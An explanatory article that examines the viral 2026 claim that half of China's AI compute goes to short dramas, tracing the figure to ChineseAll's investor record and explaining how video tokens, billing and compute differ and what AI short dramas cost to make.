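# The claim that over half of China's AI compute goes to short dramas

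## What ChineseAll said and how the wording changed

In October 2026 a claim spread through Chinese news sites and social media that half of the country's AI compute goes to making short dramas, which are low-budget phone serials, and only 15% goes to research. The numbers come from ChineseAll (中文在线, also called COL Group), a listed digital-content company that makes such dramas with AI. In June it told investors that AI short dramas and video generation together accounted for 55% of all the tokens used in China, and that software development accounted for 15%.

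A company with a financial interest in AI short dramas said that 55% of tokens went to a category wider than short dramas, but it named no source that an outsider could check. Tokens are a billing unit, and a share of tokens is not a share of compute. Caixin, in *中国半数token消耗靠AI短剧？* (2026), traced the figure to its origin on 19 October and reported that the market lacks credible third-party data on how China's tokens divide among uses. The 55% may therefore be roughly right as a share of tokens, or far off, but no evidence supports it as a share of compute.

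### The terms in the claim

Compute is the processing work that AI chips do, or their capacity to do it. Engineers measure the work in FLOPs (single arithmetic operations) and chip use in GPU-hours (one chip used for one hour).

A token is the unit in which AI services process and bill text, images or video. Huanqiu, a Chinese news site, gives the example of a user asking what the weather in Beijing is like today. The model splits the Chinese sentence into five tokens ("today", "Beijing", "weather", "how" and the question mark). A token of Chinese text is about 1.5 to 2 characters. Video takes far more tokens than text does, and Huanqiu puts one minute of AI video at 720p, a modest resolution, at over a million. The same number of text tokens would be at least 1.5 million Chinese characters.

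AI companies use compute for training, which creates or improves a model, and for inference, which runs a finished model to answer a request. The technology outlet APPSO explains in *AI 短剧，未必是“算力泔水”* (2026) that the two leave different records. A training run is a separate job on a cluster of chips, and the scheduling and billing records show how many chips it used and for how long. For inference, customers send requests to a service, and the cloud company can count the requests, the tokens and the resources they used. ChineseAll's percentages are based on "call data", meaning requests to finished models, so they exclude training, however much compute it uses.

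A token share is the percentage of all tokens that goes to one use, which is different from a compute share, the percentage of all computing work or chip time that goes to it. The share of money differs from both because prices per token vary by model.

A short drama, or micro-drama, is a serial made for phones, with episodes of a few minutes or less. Xinhua's *China's AI short-drama boom* (2026) uses the example of *Armed into the Song Dynasty*, in which five modern soldiers land in the Northern Song with rifles, a medical kit and a dwindling supply of ammunition and fuel. The series began on 22 August 2026 and by mid-November had reached 1,000 episodes, each under two minutes, and more than 4 billion views. It added about twelve episodes a day, a pace that would be hard to match with actors and cameras. The October headlines mostly used a ruder word, 爽剧, roughly "feel-good dramas", for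 stories of revenge, sudden reversals of fortune and domineering bosses.

### ChineseAll and its record of June 2026

Listed companies in China publish minutes of their meetings with investors. 中文在线's minutes, *投资者关系活动记录表* (2026), cover a roadshow in Beijing and a conference call on 1 and 2 June. They are dated 3 June, which later articles often give as the date of the meetings. Forty named institutions took part, including securities firms, fund managers and insurers.

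In the third part of its presentation, ChineseAll said that, based on the distribution of "industry call data", AI short dramas and video generation accounted for 55% of all tokens consumed in China, e-commerce and marketing for 24%, and software development for 15%. These add up to 94%. The "other 6%" in later charts is not in the record, and presumably someone got it by subtraction. ChineseAll also said that dramas and video use more than twice as many tokens as software development. That is true, but it is an odd way to describe a ratio of nearly four to one. The writer may have been cautious or had other numbers.

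ChineseAll gave two reasons for the high share. AI dramas that imitate live action need more frames and a sharper picture (1080p), so they take two to three times as many tokens as comic-style dramas at 720p. Production teams also generate the same shot repeatedly until one version satisfies the director.

Both reasons are plausible. But ChineseAll also had an interest in giving a large number, as the passage around the figures shows. It was arguing to investors that short dramas are the main field in which AI models make money. It contrasted ByteDance's video model Seedance 2.0, which came out in February 2026 and found its market in short dramas, with OpenAI's Sora, which ChineseAll said had lacked a commercial use and whose closure OpenAI announced in April. It also presented heavy token use as a strength that keeps out competitors, because small studios cannot easily afford the tokens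 for high-quality work. ChineseAll described its own business as the "deep processing" of tokens into products for the world market, and said that its average weekly token use was growing by more than 20% from one period to the next.

ChineseAll had a large commercial stake in AI short dramas. It went public as a digital publisher and now calls itself an AI-driven digital entertainment platform. It has more than 5.6 million items of content, much of it online fiction, that it can turn into dramas. In June it could make about 150 AI dramas a month, and it expected to reach a rate of 3,000 a year by the end of 2026. Its overseas app, FlareFlow, had over 37 million registered users and more than 5,000 titles, a tenth of them AI short dramas. ChineseAll said about 40% of its 2025 revenue came from overseas, but the record contains no revenue or profit figure for AI short dramas.

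The 55% figure went viral in October. Shares in Chinese AI short-drama companies surged that month, Yicai Global reported in *Chinese AI Short Drama Stocks Rise Amid Intensifying Performance Divergence*, although some of the firms said the business had yet to bring in any revenue.

ChineseAll's interest in the number does not prove it false, and the number may not be the company's own. The earliest press report, a Securities Times article of 4 June that survives as NetEase's *中文在线：AI短剧与视频生成成为第一大Token消耗场景* (2026), refers to industry data that the company "cited". Someone else may have compiled the data, but ChineseAll did not say who.

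### The missing method

Xu Xiaoke, who teaches computational communication at Beijing Normal University, wrote in Guangming Daily's *“国内一半算力都在造爽剧”论断不可信* (3 November 2026) that ChineseAll did not name an original source or say what period the data covered, what it included or how it was collected. Xu asks which industries, platforms and models make up "all token consumption in China", and whether the numbers come from commercial API calls (requests that customers' software sends to a model) or from cloud companies' statistics.

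Any of these gaps could change the result a lot. The period matters, for example, because ChineseAll says AI short dramas took off in the first quarter of 2026, when about 1,500 new ones appeared every day. Seedance 2.0 came out only in February, so samples from January and May would probably give quite different shares.

Which part of the market the data covers matters even more. The June figures leave 6% for everything that is not video, selling or software: chatbots, search, translation, homework, office work, customer service and science. Yet Doubao, ByteDance's AI model, consumes an average of more than 100 trillion tokens a day, according to Huanqiu, and ByteDance puts its users in the hundreds of millions. It seems unlikely that all such use across the country fits into 6%. That share is more plausible for a narrower market, such as the business customers of a few cloud platforms.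 If the data came from a market like that, the 55% could be accurate for it but a poor guide to China as a whole.

The categories also overlap. "Video generation" is a kind of output and "e-commerce and marketing" is a line of business, so a clip made for an advertisement belongs to both. ChineseAll did not explain which category it would be counted in. It mentioned Claude, an American model, when it discussed software development, but did not say whether a Chinese programmer's use of a foreign model counts as domestic consumption.

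APPSO doubts that anyone could have produced a national figure. A cloud platform's logs record that a video model generated ten seconds of video, but usually not whether the video was for a drama, an advertisement or a game, unless the customer labels the job or the platform guesses from the account. A national share would also need the complete call data of ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and the other platforms, which APPSO thinks is impossible to obtain. That seems a little too strong, because someone could take a sample, sort the accounts by industry and scale the result up, and the estimate might be useful. But its accuracy would depend on the sample, and nobody knows what sample was used here.

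### A second source?

The same number appears to have another source. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute, released a report on the token economy at the end of September. Qian (2026), in *Is Half of China's AI Making Slop?*, an article for the newsletter ChinaTalk, cites Caixin as saying that the report attributes 55% of token consumption "across the entire industry" to AI short dramas. By the time Qian wrote, on 30 October, the report was no longer on CAICT's website. Securities Times summarised its main points on the day of its release, in *中国信通院云计算与数字化研究所发布《词元（Token）经济发展研究报告（2026年）》*. The summary covers the token as something that companies can measure, trade and move between models, and does not mention the 55%.

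The claim about tokens would be much stronger if CAICT had measured the share itself, but there are two reasons to doubt that it did. First, the two figures agree to the percentage point, although they are nearly four months apart and the industry was growing fast in between. Two separate measurements of something so hard to measure would be unlikely to produce the same number. Second, CAICT's sentence, as Caixin quotes it, attributes the 55% to "AI short dramas" alone. The section heading in ChineseAll's record does the same, whereas the text beneath it adds video generation. A researcher who skimmed the record, or a news report about it, might well have written the sentence attributed to CAICT.

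Alternatively, both may have taken the number from the same unnamed industry data. In that case a real dataset exists and the June figures are better founded than they look, but the two sources would still be repeating a single measurement. Caixin pointed out the agreement but said credible third-party data were lacking. Until the CAICT report reappears with a source or a method, it should not count as confirmation. Its disappearance doesn't prove anything either, since institutes take documents down for many reasons and nobody has given one here.

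### From tokens to "half of compute"

The figures attracted little notice for four months. On 13 October, *55%Token流向AI短剧* (2026), by 三言财经 (Sanyan Caijing), discussed a chart that was already circulating. The chart showed the three percentages from June and the extra 6% slice. A claim that Americans spend 58% of their tokens on programming, research and business automation circulated with it.

The version that spread most widely appeared two days later. It was Jiemian News' *国内一半AI算力被指在造爽剧，用于研发仅15%* (2026), whose headline means roughly "Half of domestic AI compute said to be making feel-good dramas, only 15% used for R&D". Early the next morning, 快科技 (Kuai Keji)'s *国内一半AI算力被指在造爽剧！真正用于研发的只有15%* (2026) repeated much of the same text, but its headline added an exclamation mark and put "truly" before "used for R&D". A few hours later, 珠江新闻's *中文在线披露国内AI Token消耗55%用于短剧和视频生成* (2026) gave a one-sentence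 version. The figures were still circulating on 11 November, when TMTPost's *中国55%的Token烧在短剧，美国58%烧在代码* compared them with the American ones.

| Date (2026) | Source | Quantity | What gets the 55% | What gets the 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 June | 中文在线 (ChineseAll) | tokens | AI short dramas and video generation | software development |
| 13 October | 三言财经 | tokens, also called compute | AI short dramas and video generation; in the headline, AI short dramas | software development |
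| 15 October | Jiemian News | tokens; in the headline, compute | short dramas and video generation; in the headline, feel-good dramas | R&D |
| 16 October | 珠江新闻 | tokens | short dramas and video generation | R&D |
| 11 November | TMTPost (headline) | tokens | short dramas | no figure |

Much of the distortion came from changing "software development" to "R&D". ChineseAll wrote 软件开发, "software development", and was referring to vibe coding, in which people have a model write programs from loose instructions. Jiemian News wrote 研发, "research and development", and attributed the statement to ChineseAll's record. The two Chinese terms overlap, so the change is easy to miss and may have been an honest mistake. But a shop that has a model write its checkout page is not doing research, and the research a physics institute does by running simulations on its own machines would not appear in commercial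 token counts at all. Xu similarly says that major scientific projects run partly on internal clusters and self-hosted models, which market surveys don't cover. Some retellings even use the phrase "fundamental research", which appears in none of the October articles cited here and resembles nothing in the record.

The wording also narrowed from video generation to short dramas. ChineseAll began this itself, with the heading in its record. Video generation includes advertisements, material for games, teaching films and whatever private users make for fun, and ChineseAll never said how much of the 55% was drama. Xu objects to the narrowing because the same technology makes science films and dramas that warn old people about fraud.

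Later accounts also became vaguer about the source of the figures. By 25 October APPSO was attributing the record to "a consulting firm", which sounds much more disinterested than a producer of AI short dramas. Three days later the English-language Global Times editorial *Are AI-generated short dramas a waste of computing power?* (2026) kept the original categories and the reference to tokens, but introduced the numbers only as "a set of figures". The date changed too. Accounts that date the data to October must be wrong, because the same three percentages appear in a document of 3 June. Others mention a ChineseAll report from November, but no such document has turned up, and Xu, writing in November, still dated the figures to June.

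The claim depends on treating tokens as a measure of compute. Sanyan Caijing's article says that the chart shows tokens, then calls video generation the country's largest use of compute. The same article correctly warns readers that video and text tokens are not comparable. Jiemian's headline omits tokens altogether. Xu objects that tokens reflect the number of calls and the amount of output, and are not equivalent to the computing power used.

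Training also uses compute, so a share of tokens is not the same as a share of all compute. APPSO quotes an estimate by the consultancy Deloitte that inference makes up about two thirds of all AI compute in 2026. If the 55% were correct, every token took the same amount of compute, and China divided its compute as Deloitte estimates, short dramas and video generation would take 55% of two thirds, or about 37% of the total. But tokens do not all take the same amount of compute, so the true share could be well above or below 37%, depending on how much a video token takes compared with a text token. Qian reports that ByteDance, which makes the leading video model, has put video generation at only around 10% of its own computing capacity.

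## How video is counted in tokens and what a token costs to compute

A video token can take more than a hundred times as much computation as a text token, or somewhat less, depending on which video and text models are compared. Token counts don't reflect this difference because ByteDance's formula for billing video uses only the clip's size and length.

### How text and video become tokens

A text model takes its tokens from a fixed list called its vocabulary. According to Google's developer guide *了解词元并计算词元数量*, a token in Gemini models averages about four characters, so 100 tokens make 60 to 80 English words. A text model writes its answer one token at a time and does not go back to revise earlier tokens. Each new token takes one pass through the model's parameters, the numbers set in training.

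A video model works on the whole clip at once, in compressed form. ByteDance described its method in *Seedance 1.0* (2025), the technical report on its first Seedance model. An encoder divides the video into blocks of 16 × 16 pixels across four frames. A block has 1,024 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers, and the encoder replaces them with 48 numbers, which make up one token.

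Alibaba's open video model, described in *Wan* (2025), reaches the same block size in two stages. Its encoder compresses 8 × 8 pixels over four frames, and the model then combines each 2 × 2 group of results into one token. A 720p picture is 80 blocks wide and 45 high, so *RhymeFlow* (2026), a paper on speeding up such models, counts 3,600 tokens per compressed frame and 75,600 for a clip of 21 compressed frames.

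To generate a clip, the model starts from random noise in the shape of the compressed video. At each denoising step it processes all the tokens together, estimates the noise in them, and removes some of it. After the last step, a decoder expands the tokens into pixels. *NOVA* (2026), another paper on faster video generation, uses 40 steps for Wan 2.2 and 50 for Wan 2.1 and Tencent's HunyuanVideo. Many models also run every step twice, once with the user's prompt and once without, and use the difference to bring the video closer to the prompt.

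A video token may go through its model 40, 50 or 100 times, compared with once for a text token, but each is billed as one token.

### The billing formula

ByteDance's formula for a clip is:

tokens = width × height × frames per second × seconds ÷ 1,024

*Seedance 2.5 API Pricing Compared*, a page by Atlas Cloud, which resells access to video models, attributes the formula to both of ByteDance's official sales channels, Volcano Engine Ark in China and BytePlus ModelArk abroad. The price page for Pika's *Seedance 2.5* service gives the same formula. Sellers' pages are second-hand evidence, but ByteDance's own figures fit them well. The divisor, 1,024, is the number of pixels in a Seedance block, so the formula counts blocks. TechNode (2026) reported that ByteDance's cloud arm put a 15-second clip from Seedance 2.0 at about 308,880 tokens. At 24 frames per second, the formula gives exactly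 that number for a picture of 1,248 × 704 pixels, which is a little under standard 720p and divides evenly into 16-pixel blocks. A full 1,280 × 720 picture would give 324,000 tokens.

For five seconds of standard 720p video at 24 frames per second, Segmind's *Seedance Pricing Comparison* works out the count:

1,280 × 720 × 24 × 5 ÷ 1,024 = 108,000 tokens

One second of video at 1080p (1,920 × 1,080 pixels) comes to 48,600 tokens, within the range of 40,000 to 50,000 that Xu gives in Guangming Daily. One second at 480p (854 × 480 pixels, according to CometAPI, another reseller) comes to about 9,600.

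These counts are large compared with those for text. *Where Do the Joules Go?* (Chung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured 46 AI models and found that a chat answer averaged 717 tokens, while an answer to a hard problem, including the model's long reasoning beforehand, averaged 6,988. A single frame of 720p video, which lasts a twenty-fourth of a second, counts as 900 tokens. The five-second clip therefore has as many tokens as 150 chat answers or 15 of the longer ones, and every retake adds the same number again. If people asked a chatbot 150 questions for every five-second clip they made, video would already account for half of their tokens.

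三言财经 compared a five-second shot to the 100,000-character script of a whole drama, which understates the shot's token count. At 1.5 to 2 characters per token, the script would be only 50,000 to 67,000 tokens, and the shot would match 160,000 to 215,000 characters of text.

The formula has no term for the size of the model or the number of denoising steps. On Segmind, the five-second clip is 108,000 tokens in both the standard and fast versions of Seedance Pro, but it costs $0.27 in the standard version and $0.11 in the fast one. On Pika, the same number of tokens from the newer Seedance 2.5 costs about $1.21. Prices reflect profit margins and discounts, so they are a poor measure of computation, but differences in computation probably explain some of this elevenfold range.

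The formula also leaves out sound, which ByteDance's models have generated together with the picture since *Seedance 1.5 pro* (2025). Generating sound adds work without adding tokens. Editing, by contrast, inflates the token count. According to Atlas Cloud, ByteDance adds the length of any video the customer supplies to the length of the result, so turning a ten-second clip into another ten-second clip counts as twenty seconds. ByteDance also sets minimum charges, so a short job can be billed for more tokens than its output contains.

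### The work behind a token

To produce a text token, a model multiplies each of its active parameters by some number and adds the result to a running total. A multiplication and an addition are two FLOPs, so each token takes about two FLOPs per active parameter. The count includes only active parameters because many large models divide their parameters into groups, called experts, and use only a few groups for any one token.

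This illustrative comparison assumes a text model with 37 billion active parameters, close to the 35 billion of Qwen 3 Coder 480B, one of the models Chung and colleagues tested. The video model has 14 billion parameters, like the larger version of Wan, and runs a clip of 72,000 tokens through 40 steps. APPSO takes the token and step counts from an NVIDIA test of a five-second 720p video.

- Text: 2 × 37 billion × 100,000 tokens ≈ 7 × 10^15 FLOPs
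- Video: 2 × 14 billion × 72,000 tokens × 40 steps ≈ 8 × 10^16 FLOPs

The clip takes about eleven times as much computation as the text, although it has fewer tokens and the video model is less than half the size. Per token, it takes about fifteen times as much. The 72,000 figure counts tokens inside the model rather than billed tokens, but the billing formula gives the same number for five seconds at 16 frames per second. At 24 frames per second, it gives 108,000.

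This calculation leaves out attention, the operation in which each token draws information from the others. A clip with twice as many tokens has four times as many pairs of tokens, so the compute needed for full attention grows with the square of the clip's length and the square of the number of pixels in each frame. Delavande, Pierrard and Luccioni (2025), in *Video Killed the Energy Budget*, calculated the FLOPs of each part of the small version of Wan and then measured the model's time and energy use on an NVIDIA H100 chip. Both rose in proportion to the number of steps, with an average error of 2%, and roughly with the square of resolution and length, with average errors of between 7% and 14%.

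The larger Wan 2.2 behaves in the same way. *Where Compute Matters* (2026) reports that one pass over a 121-frame clip takes 16.8 seconds at 480 × 832 pixels and 66.6 seconds at 704 × 1,280. The higher-resolution clip has 2.3 times as many tokens and takes about four times as long. Splitting these timings into a part that grows with the token count and a part that grows with its square gives a rough estimate that attention would take about 70% of the time for a clip of 72,000 tokens. The video figure above would then rise from 8 × 10^16 to around 2.5 × 10^17 FLOPs, and to twice that if the model runs each step both with and without the prompt.

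A full measurement gives an even higher number. Delavande and colleagues ran the 14-billion-parameter Wan 2.1 at its default settings of 50 steps and 81 frames at 720p, and generating one clip took 1,875 seconds (31 minutes) on an H100. From tests on the smaller Wan, they estimated that the chip sustains about 46% of its peak of 989 trillion FLOPs per second. If the same holds for the larger model, the clip took about 8.5 × 10^17 FLOPs, more than a hundred times the figure for the 100,000 text tokens. This comparison slightly overstates the gap, because the text figure omits attention, which text models also use, and the video software tested lacked several known optimisations.

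Attention also makes the compute per video token depend on the length of the clip. A 15-second clip has the same number of tokens as three five-second clips of the same size, but with full attention, generating it in one go takes three times as much attention work as generating the three clips separately. This matters more as clips get longer. Seedance 2.0 makes clips of up to 15 seconds, according to *Seedance 2.0* (2026), and its successor makes clips of up to 30 seconds.

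Measuring compute in FLOPs makes the gap between video and text look wider than it is in chip time. When a text model generates an answer, the chip fetches parameters and stored parts of the conversation from memory for every token, and its arithmetic units sit idle much of the time. A pass over a video clip involves so many calculations at once that the units stay busy. An hour of chip time therefore yields more FLOPs for video than for text.

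Energy use reflects some of this. Chung and colleagues measured text and video on the same type of chip, NVIDIA's B200, using the settings that took the least energy for each. In the table, the video's token count comes from ByteDance's billing formula, and the last column is energy per token.

| Output | Tokens | Energy (joules) | Joules per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average chat answer | 717 | 184 | 0.26 |
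| Average long reasoning answer | 6,988 | 4,625 | 0.66 |
| HunyuanVideo clip, 129 frames at 720p | about 116,000 | 1,160,000 | 10 |

By this measure, a video token takes 15 to 40 times as much energy as a text token. HunyuanVideo, run with its default number of steps, was the most demanding video model tested. The clip that used the least energy in the study took 26,000 joules.

### What narrows or reverses the gap

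The number of steps is the easiest thing to change. In distillation, developers train a copy of a video model to produce roughly the same result in a few steps instead of dozens. *JetDiffusion* (2026) compares such copies on VBench, a standard test of video quality. The 14-billion-parameter Wan 2.1 scores 81.82 with 50 steps, and a distilled version called TurboDiffusion scores 81.57 with four. The distilled version does slightly better on picture quality and worse on matching the prompt. JetDiffusion itself uses three steps and skips 90% of the attention computation.

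Excluding attention, the video clip in the illustrative comparison takes 6 × 10^15 FLOPs with three steps instead of 40, slightly less than the text. Video and text then take almost the same compute per token.

Commercial services have a strong reason to use these methods, and ByteDance reports that distillation and other optimisations made both Seedance 1.0 and Seedance 1.5 pro more than ten times faster. *Seedance 1.0* also describes a model that avoids full attention, with some layers comparing tokens only within a frame and others comparing them across frames but only inside small windows. The model makes a 480p clip first, and a second model refines it to 720p or 1080p.

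ByteDance says that Seedance 1.0 makes a five-second 1080p clip in 41.4 seconds on an NVIDIA L20, a much weaker chip than the H100. The billing formula gives 243,000 tokens for that clip. In 41.4 seconds, an H100 at its full theoretical speed could do about 4 × 10^16 FLOPs, or 1.7 × 10^11 per video token. That is a little over twice the FLOPs per token of the assumed text model, which has 37 billion active parameters. The L20's maximum speed is several times lower than the H100's, so if a single L20 made the clip, each video token took fewer FLOPs than a text token from that model.

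That result may not apply to the models that studios use now. ByteDance describes Seedance 2.0 as a large-scale architecture that generates picture and sound together, and charges 46 yuan ($6.40) per million tokens for it, compared with $2.50 for Seedance Pro. The higher price could reflect more computation per token or strong demand for the best model on the market. ByteDance also offers a faster variant of Seedance 2.0, so computation per token may differ even between versions of the same model.

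Model size can move the ratio either way. Wan comes in versions with 1.3 billion and 14 billion parameters, and ByteDance's earlier *Seaweed-7B* (2025) falls between them. Delavande and colleagues found that for clips of the same size and length, the small Wan used 79 watt-hours of chip energy and the large one used 360. Text models vary at least as much. Chung and colleagues compared two Qwen models of about 30 billion parameters each, and the one that activates only 3 billion per token used 3.6 times less energy per token than the one that activates them all. Smaller video models don't always use less energy, though. CogVideoX 1.5, with 5 billion parameters, used more than the 14-billion-parameter Wan, largely because its default picture is bigger.

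Caching further widens the gap between token counts and compute, probably more for software development than for most uses. A coding assistant resends much of the same material, such as program files and the conversation so far, with each new request. The provider can store the results of processing that text and reuse them. Novita AI, which sells access to many models, charges $1.60 per million input tokens for DeepSeek V4 Pro but only $0.135 when the input is already in the cache. If a survey of call data counts cached tokens like any others, its count for programming will include many tokens that took hardly any computing. Token shares would then overstate how much compute goes to programming and understate how much goes to video.

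Treating video's share of tokens as its share of compute could produce a large error in either direction. Suppose video makes up 55% of tokens and text the rest. If a video token takes fifteen times as many FLOPs as a text token, as in the illustrative comparison, video accounts for 95% of inference compute. If both take the same number, it accounts for 55%. If a video token takes a third as many, which the L20 timing makes possible, it accounts for 29%. Choosing among these figures requires knowing which models handled the calls, how many steps the video models ran and how much of the text came from a cache.

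## How AI short dramas are made and how many there are

Producers of AI short dramas usually use a text model for the script, an image model for the characters and a video model for the shots. The video model accounts for nearly all the tokens. The number of tokens per finished minute depends mostly on how many times the producer has to generate each shot, and estimates range from three or four attempts to fifty. China's broadcasting regulator counted about 550,000 new short dramas in the first ten months of 2026, over 94% of them made with AI. Most of these dramas probably drew too few viewers to recover their costs.

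### From script to release

Jiang Lan, who used to work in e-commerce, made the science-fiction series *Guixu* (归墟) on his own. *技术赋能、政策护航、良性竞争* (2026), in People's Daily's overseas edition, describes his method. An episode of about eight minutes takes him a week. He spends half that time deciding which conflict the episode should advance and what scenes and objects he needs to resolve it. At this stage, he uses a text-based AI agent to draft scripts, propose plot turns and look things up. He told a reporter in 华龙网's *90后奶爸离职手搓AI短剧《归墟》 爆火后说“别全职入局”* (2026) that when he needed a way for a creature to grow to a great size, the model drew on academic journals and he picked the explanation that sounded most credible.

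An image model then produces the characters and places, followed by the storyboard, a series of stills that fixes what each shot will show. Producers can give these stills to the video model with a written prompt, so that a character's face stays the same from shot to shot. Jiang's prompt for a scene of a few seconds may be one or two thousand Chinese characters long. Generating the images and video takes him three or four days per episode.

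Jiang then revises. If the first version of a speech shows only the speaker's face for 20 or 30 seconds, he adds shots of startled listeners, a clenched fist or a frown, and the video model has to generate each one. AI tools can also edit the episode, add subtitles and, if the video model hasn't already generated the voices, dub it. The episode then goes to a platform for release, labeled as AI-made.

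Other creators leave more of this to software. Lu Yan (2026), in Beijing Review's *The rise of AI-generated micro-dramas*, describes an office worker, known online as A Yan, who wrote his own prompts for two months and got almost nothing usable. He then switched to OiiOii.ai, which turns a plain description, such as "hundreds of swords attacking monsters", into characters, a storyboard and finished shots. Foreign editions can add another round of generation. According to 杨 (2026), in China Securities Journal's *AI短剧半年规模超220亿 产业爆发重塑内容生产逻辑*, exporters used to translate the subtitles, swap faces and match lip movements, but now change the characters' whole appearance and cultural setting.

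The text work uses few tokens compared with generating video. Huace, a film and television company, has a model that can process a novel of 1.2 million characters, or 600,000 to 800,000 tokens, in about half an hour to assess whether it would make a good drama. A single attempt at one minute of 720p video at 24 frames per second counts as 1.3 million tokens. Jiang's longest prompts are about 1,300 tokens at most.

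### How many attempts a shot takes

Video models often get hands, limbs and movement wrong, so producers generate shots repeatedly. They call this 抽卡, "drawing cards", as in a game of chance. None of the available figures for these retakes comes from a survey.

DoNews' *1.6 亿播放赚 39 万* (2026) reports that one usable five-second shot usually takes seven or eight attempts. At about 0.6 yuan per second of 720p video, each attempt costs 3 yuan and a usable shot costs more than 20. The article also says that production teams discard 70% to 80% of their clips, which it wrongly treats as equivalent. That discard rate means three to five attempts per usable shot, whereas eight attempts would mean discarding almost 88%.

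A figure from Kunlun Tech, which makes AI dramas, may support the lower estimate. Its vice president, Huang Qiang, said at a Beijing conference in November that the success rate of turning 100 generated clips into one good drama had never exceeded 20%, according to Xinhua's *AI-made micro-dramas boom in China as industry turns to quality* (2026). He blamed badly organised production rather than the models. If Huang meant that at most a fifth of the clips were usable, a shot takes at least five attempts. But he may have meant that at most a fifth of such batches produced a good drama, in which case the figure is little help in estimating retakes.

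Difficult shots take far more attempts. 紫牛新闻's *《归墟》《非妖哉》接连出圈* (2026) reports that the creator of *Feiyaozai* (非妖哉), a supernatural series made by one person apart from the professional dubbing, tried a shot of a moving scroll 40 or 50 times. The creator remembered this one shot as hard, so the figure does not indicate how many attempts an average shot takes.

Another ratio in circulation, 18 to 1, compares still images generated with still images used. Wang Zhiyuan (2026), in the Huxiu column *AI漫剧的老板们在给算力打工*, cites a production that generated 1,700 images to get the 95 in its storyboard. Multiplying a drama's video tokens by 18 would be a mistake. The 1,700 images equal the number of frames in 71 seconds of video.

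Producers' spending gives a rough check on these numbers. *Guixu* cost about 2,000 yuan of compute per finished minute. At Seedance 2.0's price of 46 yuan per million tokens, a minute of video costs about 60 yuan at 720p and 134 yuan at 1080p. If Jiang paid that price and spent everything on video, he generated each minute about 34 times at 720p, or 15 times at 1080p. Some contractors charge only 200 yuan a minute for a finished drama. Even if they spent all of it on video, they could afford only five or six attempts per shot at DoNews' price of 0.6 yuan per second. Seven or eight attempts therefore can't be normal for the cheapest dramas, unless their producers pay much less for video than DoNews assumes.

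### Lifelike dramas and comic-style ones

ChineseAll says lifelike dramas use two to three times as many tokens as comic-style ones (漫剧, animated like comics or cartoons). The billing formula explains most of this difference. A 1080p picture has 2.25 times as many pixels as a 720p one, so a clip of the same length and frame rate has 2.25 times as many tokens. Also going from 24 to 30 frames per second would raise the ratio to 2.8.

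Higher resolution matters more for lifelike dramas, probably because skin, hair and cloth start to look false at 720p, while flat colours and drawn outlines lose little. Viewers also notice a wrong hand more readily on a realistic person than on a cartoon, so lifelike shots may need more retakes. The difference in compute could be larger than the difference in tokens, because full attention takes about five times the computation for 2.25 times the tokens.

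Most AI short dramas are now lifelike rather than comic-style. On Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, lifelike dramas made up over 70% of AI titles in June and comic-style dramas less than 28%, according to 杨. China News Service's *微短剧二季度成绩单* (2026) cites an industry body, the China Netcasting Services Association, which puts the lifelike share of AI dramas at nearly 90% for the second quarter. The two sources may define AI dramas differently. Many lifelike dramas may also be made at 720p to save money, and ChineseAll's ratio would not apply to those.

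### What a minute costs

The widely quoted price of 200,000 yuan for a 12-episode AI drama comes from *Guixu* alone. Jiang told the reporter in August that compute had cost him about 2,000 yuan a minute on average. At about eight minutes each, 12 episodes run for about 96 minutes, which brings the total to about 192,000 yuan. Xinhua repeated the figures in November and rounded the total to 200,000. The figures cover only compute, not Jiang's own labour, which he puts at more than ten hours a day.

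*Guixu* is expensive because it has monsters, caves and crowded fights, and the video model kept putting the fighters in the wrong places. Jiang also once made a film in a week for a few hundred yuan, and it won him a prize of 50,000 yuan.

In People's Daily's *AI要给微短剧“洗牌”？* (2026), a producer in Hunan said that a drama of 60 two-minute episodes, or 120 minutes in total, used to cost 500,000 to 600,000 yuan with live actors. With AI, the whole production now costs less than 200,000 yuan.

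Most AI dramas cost far less per minute. Huang Haonan, who founded the production company Jiangyou Culture, said in October that mass-produced comic dramas cost 400 yuan a minute and better ones about 1,000. According to the AI-written digest attached to Caixin's *How AI Took Over China’s Micro-Drama Industry in 90 Days* (2026), contractors had cut their prices from between 800 and 1,000 yuan a minute to 200, close to what they paid for compute.

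| Production | Yuan per finished minute | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| One individual creator (Wang) | 60 | compute, including discarded clips |
| Cheapest contract work (Caixin) | 200 | price to the client |
| A Yan's three-minute episodes (Lu Yan) | 330–670 | production |
| Mass-produced comic dramas (Wang) | 400 | production |
| Six episodes of a comic drama in Zhengzhou (DoNews) | nearly 800 | compute |
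| 60-episode drama (People's Daily) | 1,000–1,500 | production |
| *Guixu* (华龙网) | 2,000 | compute |
| Custom work (紫牛新闻) | 10,000–20,000 | price to the client |

Compute alone costs from 60 to 2,000 yuan a minute. The Zhengzhou producer had agreed to make 180 minutes at 400 yuan a minute, then spent 10,000 yuan on compute for the first six episodes, about twice what the client was paying for them. Treating *Guixu* as the typical AI drama would overstate the industry's token use several times over.

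Sources disagree about how much of the cost is compute. At the beginning of 2026, wages made up 60% of the budget of a mass-produced drama and compute 30%, according to Wang. By October, wages had fallen to between 30% and 40%, and compute was the largest item. An animation director quoted by Caixin puts video generation at over 95% of costs, which seems possible only if wages are left out or one person does everything. Spending also doesn't closely track the amount of compute used. Some Chinese cloud companies raised their prices in April, by up to 34% for AI chips, so the same drama could cost more without using more compute.

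### How many dramas there are

After Seedance 2.0 came out in February, live-action work soon dried up in Hengdian, the film town in eastern China where many short dramas were shot. Demand for the model was so high, according to Caixin, that a single shot could take over an hour to generate, and staff worked at night to avoid the queue. ByteDance's drama app, Hongguo, also contributed to the decline in live-action work when it stopped guaranteeing payments to mid-tier live-action producers late in February. A live-action drama had needed a crew of nearly 40 and 300,000 to 400,000 yuan, while an AI drama needed fewer than ten people and less than 100,000 yuan.

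The regulator, the National Radio and Television Administration, and the association both count the new titles. *广电总局：前8个月上线微短剧中AI剧超九成* (白, 2026) reports the regulator's figures to August, and Xinhua reports them to October. Lu Yan's article gives the association's quarterly figures.

| Period of 2026 | Counted by | New short dramas | Made with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–March | association | 128,000 | 122,000 (95%) |
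| April–June | association | 239,000 | 153,000 (64%) |
| January–June | association | 367,000 | 275,000 (75%) |
| January–August | regulator | 430,000 | over 90% |
| January–October | regulator | about 550,000 | over 94% |

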